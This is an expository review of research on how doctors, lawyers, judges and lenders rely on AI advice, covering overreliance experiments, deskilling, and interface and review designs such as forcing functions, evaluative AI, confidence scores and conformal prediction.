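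*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that evaluators of legal AI ask whether each important claim has support from an authority that applies in the right place, at the right date and in the right court, and whether the answer omits any such authority. This would not catch every bad argument. Hicks describes a test that Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, ran on AI-written briefs. The strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments made in earlier filings. No citation is wrong in such a brief, so only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice the problem.

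In court, the opposing side has a reason to look for any missing case. A physician who reads a summary of three favourable trials has no opponent to mention a fourth, larger trial in which the drug failed. She has to search for it herself or rely on a review based on a search for every trial.

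## How professionals act on AI advice

A physician has to find the mistakes in an AI answer herself, because no opponent is looking for them. Researchers can measure how often professionals catch such mistakes by deliberately including wrong advice and counting how many people follow it. Most of these experiments involve doctors, a few involve law students and judges, and hardly any involve loan officers.

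### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice that is right and rejecting advice that is wrong. A professional can fail at either half.

| | Professional accepts it | Professional rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

It is hard to tell from average accuracy which of these a professional is doing. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. Dr Adams accepts everything it suggests. Dr Baker accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 90% of the wrong advice. For simplicity, assume she always finds the correct diagnosis when she rejects wrong advice.

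| Out of 100 cases | Dr Adams | Dr Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 90 | 81 |
| Rejects right advice | 0 | 9 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 10 | 1 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 0 | 9 |
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 90 |

The two doctors look identical in the hospital's statistics. But if the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool's accuracy drops to 70%, Dr Adams's accuracy also drops to 70%. Dr Baker still gets 90 of 100 cases right, 63 by accepting good advice and 27 by rejecting bad advice.

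These labels depend on hindsight. If Dr Adams gets only 80% of cases right on her own, and nothing in the patient's file or on the screen distinguishes the ten wrong suggestions from the other ninety, then accepting every suggestion is the best she can do. An experiment on overreliance is therefore fair only if the participants have enough information to spot the errors.

Researchers also need to know what people would have decided without the advice, because a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the software may have reached it on her own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When its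 main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they could not. Counting agreement alone would have greatly exaggerated the overreliance, and in a study this small the remaining gap of 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The assistant also improved diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three per consultation, and the share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62.3% without the assistant to 74.6% with it. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with the vendor.

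Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations of clinical AI often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians, and should move beyond measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task. For example, a physician might disbelieve a sepsis alert but order a blood test to be safe. In the table above, this would count as a rejection, although the alert changed what she did.

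### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

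Each clinician assessed two cases without AI and six with a model's ratings for the three diseases. Three of the six sets of ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age.

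Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, but this recovery was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps may therefore still partly offset the bias, but the experiment rules out their recovering all 11 points.

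The maps had a fair chance of working, since they pointed to the fault. Jabbour said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A bright patch over a collarbone correctly shows what the model relied on, but the clinician has to work out that the bone looks old, that the model is using age as a shortcut, and that she should discount its rating. She may instead assume that the software has detected something she missed.

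A hospital that watched only its average accuracy could easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose the effects without heat maps carried over to practice and the bias affected one patient in ten. Average accuracy would still rise:

0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 ≈ +1.5 percentage points

The average would fall only if the bias affected more than about one patient in five. But the affected patients, perhaps everyone over 80, would get much worse diagnoses than before the hospital bought the software.

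The size of the effect in a real hospital is uncertain. The clinicians in the survey could not examine the patients, order another test or ask a colleague, and nobody would suffer if they were wrong. Half of the AI ratings they saw came from a biased model, which is probably far more than they would see at work. They saw only three such ratings each, so they had little chance to learn how the models behaved. In a hospital, further tests might correct some errors, but clinicians may have less time to think.

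### Radiologists and accurate advice

Even good advice may not improve decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

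The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a formula that combined its probabilities with a radiologist's own would have beaten 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The AI improved their accuracy when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. It also tended to make radiologists more accurate if they were uncertain without it, and less accurate if they were highly confident that an abnormality was absent. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

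The researchers trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, which is the opposite of automation bias. If they had made only this mistake, they would still have done better with the AI than without it. But they also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its assessment and theirs were based on the same image.

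Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 70%. The AI also reports 70%, entirely because of the same shadow. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the two sets of odds:

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or a probability of about 84%

The AI has given her no new information, so she should have stayed at 70%. If it had found a second abnormality she had missed, the higher figure might have been justified. She cannot tell from a probability alone which of these happened.

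Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and only a few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The calculation covers two broad types of abnormality on chest X-rays and one older model, so it is a poor guide to how a hospital should divide its work today. But it does show why pairing a human with an accurate AI may work no better than using one of them alone.

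Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked more closely at 140 of these radiologists and 15 findings. They measured error as the difference between the probability a radiologist gave and the one the specialists gave, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was within 20 points of the specialists, it reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points. The first group contained 176,130 assessments and the second only 371, so these large increases barely affected the overall average. Advice that put a probability too high was generally more harmful than advice that put it too low by the same amount.

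Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Nor did weaker radiologists gain most, once the researchers measured unaided skill and the benefit from AI on separate sets of patients. They had seemed to at first because anyone who happens to do badly on one set of readings tends to do better on the next, with or without AI. A hospital that wants to give the tool only to the radiologists it helps would have to test each of them with it.

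Experience may still help people resist advice that is clearly wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

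These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who measured the overall effect of mostly good advice. The mammogram experiment isolated the effect of bad advice. Experts did better than novices on those cases but still got more than half of them wrong. However, a tool that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor product. The experiment also had no readings without a suggestion, and some of those 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway.

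### Physicians and language models

Early trials with language models suggested underreliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, but this did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only the usual sources. The physicians with access to GPT-4 may have fallen short of its solo score partly because of how they questioned it, since the researchers had prepared the prompt for the solo attempt.

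*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested for automation bias among 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

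About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice on half the cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. It was probably larger on the three flawed cases alone, because this average includes the cases where both groups received sound advice.

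The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It had no untrained group either, so the course may have helped, though clearly not enough. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy to well below the baseline. The review also notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which is a concern for risk scores because physicians can rarely confirm them at the bedside.

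A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), repeated the design with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations again contained errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians saw the errors, so the trial did not measure the harm they caused. But physicians who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, which suggests that the others accepted some errors they could have caught. Because the researchers wrote the errors, the age of the model matters less in these trials than in most. A better model should make fewer serious mistakes, but physicians still have to recognise the ones it makes.

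Evidence from real consultations is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. A computer program did little better than guessing when it tried to tell the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's help from the notes of those who had not. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. However, the researchers did not plant any wrong assessments, so the similar notes cannot show what physicians would have done with one.

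Many hospitals still depend on a physician to review AI output before anyone acts on it. AHRQ, the US government agency that researches healthcare quality, cautions that this relies on people reviewing the output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### Law students, judges and lenders

Legal writing on overreliance on AI draws mostly on court incidents. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that overreliance could turn the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act into a formality, and gives the example of US federal judge Julien Xavier Neals, who withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025 because it contained made-up quotations and misdescribed cases. Because such incidents only involve errors that got through, they can't be used to estimate what share of errors lawyers catch.

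In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned senior law students to complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources before it answers, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did not. Both tools improved the overall quality of the students' work and made them more productive on most tasks. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also submitted some invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI.

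That result suggests a tool's design can matter as much as how carefully its user checks the output. But the researchers counted only the false statements left in the finished work, not those the students had found and removed. Students also differ from practising lawyers, who know their field better but have clients and deadlines.

In a field experiment with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) randomized, case by case, whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This score uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

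Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the experiment to examine whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but because the score was provided in randomly chosen cases, the researchers could still compare the judge's errors with and without it. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* found that the score's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge.

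The Public Safety Assessment is a points system with published weights, so opacity cannot explain why it failed to help. The judge also had information that the score leaves out, such as the details of the current charge, so ignoring the score may have been appropriate. The result comes from a single county, and another court might use the score differently.

There is little evidence on lenders. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports an experiment at a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. Credit committees received a computed score with randomly chosen applications. The scores made the committees more productive, and members also worked harder when they merely expected to see a score later. The experiment predates current AI and did not test whether the committees would catch a wrong score.

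The medical results may not carry over to lending. A radiologist can look at the image again, but a loan officer has no comparable evidence of whether someone will repay, and the lender may not let the officer overrule the score. An experiment could plant errors that an officer can detect, such as another person's debt in the applicant's file, and count how many officers question the result.

### Whether people and AI do better together

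Single trials give such different results partly because they use different tasks and tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

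(average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary, so a g of 0.5 means the groups' average scores differ by half of that spread.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The second comparison sets a high standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better, and the law may require a person to decide anyway. It is still the relevant comparison for a hospital that expects a doctor with AI to outperform either alone.

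The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for two very different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |
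| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the software has confused two species, but someone who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones has no basis for overruling the AI and will sometimes reject good advice. AI advice is therefore safest for professionals who are already good at the task and need it least.

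The type of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, as in most diagnostic experiments, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether the AI gave an explanation or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

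Most of the AI systems in that analysis were predictive models that are now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. They found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

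AI agents carried out almost all of this newer analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Unlike in 2024, people improved more on what they achieved alone when the AI gave explanations, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the experiments probably used models older than those on sale in late 2026.

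If the pattern continues, as models improve there will be more tasks on which a professional's changes make the AI's answer worse on average. According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI consistently outperforms physicians, it will also outperform physicians who use AI.

The experiments support this for the tasks they tested. But much of a physician's work happens before such a task begins, when she examines the patient, decides which symptoms matter and finds out what the records omit. In experiments, the AI usually receives this information in a finished case description. An AI that works alone also carries the same risk as Dr Adams, who accepts every suggestion. It may perform very well on average, but nobody is there to notice when a new scanner or a biased shortcut makes it fail for one group of patients.

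### Loss of skill

Professionals who use AI every day may also lose some of the skill they need to catch its errors. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Software can mark suspicious areas on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

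The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that regular use of the software had made them less attentive when they worked without it.

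Critics replied that something else could have changed at the same time. The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the software was introduced, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and tired doctors may miss more. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the first. Since trials generally find that this software raises detection, the low figure suggests that workload or the mix of patients explains at least part of the fall.

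Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark growths, a habit that could fade after a few weeks without it. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI and periodically test them all without it.

People who are still learning may be at greater risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly during practice, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. Trainee doctors and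 lawyers are older and have more reason to learn, so the figures may not apply to them. The analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues also do not establish what happens to people's skills over time.

A hospital might not notice such a decline while its software works well. Suppose that after some years Dr Baker rejects only 60% of wrong advice instead of 90%. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, a drop that could easily be mistaken for chance variation. If the tool's accuracy then drops to 70%, hers falls to 81%, but it would have stayed at 90% with her old skill.

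## Displays and working procedures that help users catch errors

Checking AI advice takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong, so busy professionals have a reason to skip them. Employers and software designers can make checks quicker, make them harder to skip, or direct people to the outputs most likely to be wrong.

### Making a check quicker than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked online workers to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and if the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

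On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, which measured 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. With the route, people could check the answer by following a line and looking for a wall, instead of searching the whole maze.

The route helped people catch wrong answers only when it was easy to read. People who saw it as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no route. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. A real product can mark errors this way only if other software can detect them, for example by checking whether a cited case is in a database.

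People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people overrely on AI partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. If this also applies to professionals, a hospital that allows two minutes for each alert is encouraging its doctors to accept alerts without checking them.

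*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the AI's answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with AI did not beat both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern supports their theory but does not really test it.

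They compare the ideal AI output to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished map border by border. If answers are this easy to check, even a poor tool can help. Suppose a person sorts images correctly 80% of the time and an AI only 10% of the time, but she can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts its right answers and does the rest herself:

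0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%

The information a user needs to see depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a route to one shows only that the exit can be reached. The user needs to see the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, a physician choosing between three drugs learns little from a display that presents the evidence for only one.

A hospital tool that writes "allergic to penicillin" can show the relevant line of the patient's record beside the claim, so the doctor can check it in seconds. No display can let a user check a prediction against a record in this way, but a lender's software can show the source and age of each input so that the loan officer can check them quickly.

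### Deciding before seeing the advice

Users may skip even a quick check. Medicine already uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, to make clinicians stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted these measures for AI advice and tested them in an experiment with 199 online workers.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice before they saw the AI's, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. On the questions where the AI was wrong, the results were:

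| | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over simply making them wait.

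Across all questions, people identified the right ingredient about as often with forcing as without it (57% versus 56%). Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. These designs therefore suit work where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Users found the forcing designs more complex. In general, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when its advice was wrong, so a hospital that chooses software by staff preference may pick the less safe version. People who enjoy mental effort tended to benefit more from forcing. Delaying each result by 30 seconds would add 50 minutes of waiting to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 scans.

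Asking professionals to decide first takes even more time, because they have to do the whole task themselves. But it leaves a record of their unaided judgment, which a hospital can use to check whether the AI improves a particular doctor's decisions and whether her own skill is declining.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Another approach is to withhold the AI's recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, imagines two friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most AI tools work like Bluster, but when Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

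In Miller's design, which he calls evaluative AI, a physician might enter pneumonia and heart failure as possible diagnoses. The software lists the findings for and against each, and she can add a third diagnosis and compare again. The software never selects a diagnosis, so she has no recommendation to accept without thinking. Miller intends the design for fairly important, infrequent decisions when the person has time to explore the options.

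One way to calculate the evidence is to give each finding a weight:

weight = log(share of patients with the disease who have the finding / share of patients without the disease who have it)

Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 40% of similar patients without pneumonia. The ratio is 2, so the weight is positive and fever supports the diagnosis. If 10% of patients with pneumonia have a clear X-ray, compared with 50% of the others, the ratio is 0.2, so a clear X-ray counts against pneumonia more strongly than fever counts for it. The software can add the weights if the findings are independent among patients with pneumonia and among those without it.

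Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a design that weighs the evidence for and against each possible answer. It led to more accurate decisions than a recommendation or an explanation alone, and people relied on the AI less. However, they were slightly more likely than people who received a recommendation to reject the AI when it was right. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same idea to images, with a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

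However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions. Its participants engaged only superficially with the evidence on each side. This fits the findings from the maze experiments, because reading two lists of evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. The design also depends on the physician considering the right diagnosis. Miller allows the software to help narrow down the options, but a list of likely diagnoses is close to a recommendation.

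### Criticism of the user's own plan

AI can also be used to criticise a professional's own conclusions. A doctor enters her diagnosis and treatment plan, and the software looks for problems, such as a test result that does not fit the diagnosis or a drug that should not be taken with the patient's other medicines. The doctor can check each objection separately, which is usually quicker than checking a whole diagnosis. However, she still has to write down her reasoning in enough detail for the software to criticise it.

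*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) included this kind of criticism in a larger procedure. The team, which included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, gave instructions to a version of GPT-4 and tested it with 70 US physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the software then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physician could discuss the case with the AI before giving a final answer.

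The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see the AI's assessment before or after giving their own. The average scores for diagnostic reasoning were:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with the usual reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's assessment second | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This result does not necessarily contradict the advice to decide first, because the trial measured something different from the experiment with meals. The AI was usually right, and the researchers did not plant errors in its answers, so a doctor who followed it would have scored well. The trial shows that the procedure helps doctors use good advice,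 but it provides little evidence about whether they would catch bad advice.

The order affected the AI too. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system together with the case, and the AI often repeated them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Such agreement is not an independent second opinion, but software could prevent the copying by having the AI assess the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

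Among the physicians who decided first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's assessment. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case, since the trial had no comparison group that revised its answers without AI. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 without this procedure showed no significant improvement on the same cases. But only 8% of participants in the new trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier one, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference. The new trial also tested the procedure as a whole, so it is unclear how much the critiques contributed.

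Open discussion helped one physician catch an error. The AI said that a patient had a fever, but the physician could check this against the case description, which gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. She pointed this out and the AI corrected itself.

### Stated confidence

If software reliably showed which of its answers were uncertain, professionals could concentrate on checking those. Many predictive models already display a probability beside each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of the answers marked "90%" are correct. To test this, a hospital can group past answers by their displayed probability and count how many in each group were right. An individual doctor rarely has enough cases to do this.

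To be useful, a confidence figure has to be calibrated and also lower when the answer is wrong. If a tool is right 95% of the time and displays "95%" beside every answer, the figure is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from it which answers to check. If a language model writes "I am 90% sure" in its answer, the hospital has to test that figure against results like any other.

Users may still ignore an AI's confidence score. In one version of the meal experiment, the screen displayed the score whenever it was low. People who saw it did not do significantly better than those who saw only the suggestion and explanation. A hospital may therefore benefit more from using confidence scores to decide which cases a doctor must review than from only displaying them.

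### Prediction sets and abstention

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's scores into a list of possible answers with a known chance of including the right one. It works with almost any predictive model, and users do not need to see inside it. Suppose a hospital wants lists that include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time:

1. It collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the developer did not use to train the model.
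2. It gives each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 70%, the error score is 0.3.
3. It puts the scores in order and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis with an error score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis that the model considers at least 15% likely.

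If the model gives a new patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure and 7% of chronic lung disease, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives another patient a 95% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia. A longer list shows the doctor that the model cannot distinguish between the conditions on it.

For n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is:

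P(the list includes the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient is like the 99 past ones, her error score is equally likely to fall at any position when all 100 scores are ranked, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce longer lists.

The guarantee depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that the past and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating sicker patients, the assumption fails and the lists may miss the correct diagnosis more often than promised.

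The 90% is also an average over all patients. If one patient in ten is over 80, the lists could include the correct diagnosis for 92% of younger patients but only 72% of older ones and still average 90%. A hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for older patients if it has enough of their past cases. The method is much easier to use for a fixed set of diagnoses than for a legal memo, which a model could write in countless ways.

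Software can also abstain, giving no answer and leaving the case to a person. A hospital might set it to answer only when its list of possible diagnoses contains a single entry. Abstention lowers the error rate among the answers given only if the software withholds a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI, for example, left most legal questions without a full answer but still hallucinated often when it gave one.

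### Choosing which outputs to review

Confidence scores can help reviewers catch more errors in less time. Suppose an insurer uses AI to summarise 1,000 medical files, and 50 of the summaries contain a serious error. Staff could review every summary for 4 minutes, or spend 10 minutes on each of the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. If those 200 contain 35 of the errors, and reviewers catch 40% of errors in 4 minutes and 80% in 10, reviewing only the 200 would take half as long and catch 28 errors instead of 20.

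| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 200 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 67 hours | 33 hours |
| Errors in the summaries reviewed | 50 | 35 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 28 |
| Errors missed by reviewers | 30 | 7 |
| Errors that nobody looked for | 0 | 15 |

Reviewers catch more errors in half the time when they review fewer summaries. They may also stay alert more easily, because more than one in six of the summaries they review contains an error, compared with one in 20 overall.

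The advantage depends on how well the confidence scores separate right summaries from wrong ones. If the scores were no better than chance, the 200 summaries would contain about 10 errors and the reviewers would catch 8. To match a review of every summary, the 200 must contain at least 25 errors. The insurer can find out how many they contain only by also checking some of the summaries to which the software gave high confidence scores.

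The 15 confident errors are the main weakness of this approach. They may share a cause, as with the biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in every patient aged 80 or over. Such a model could be confident in exactly the cases it gets wrong, so no reviewer would see them.

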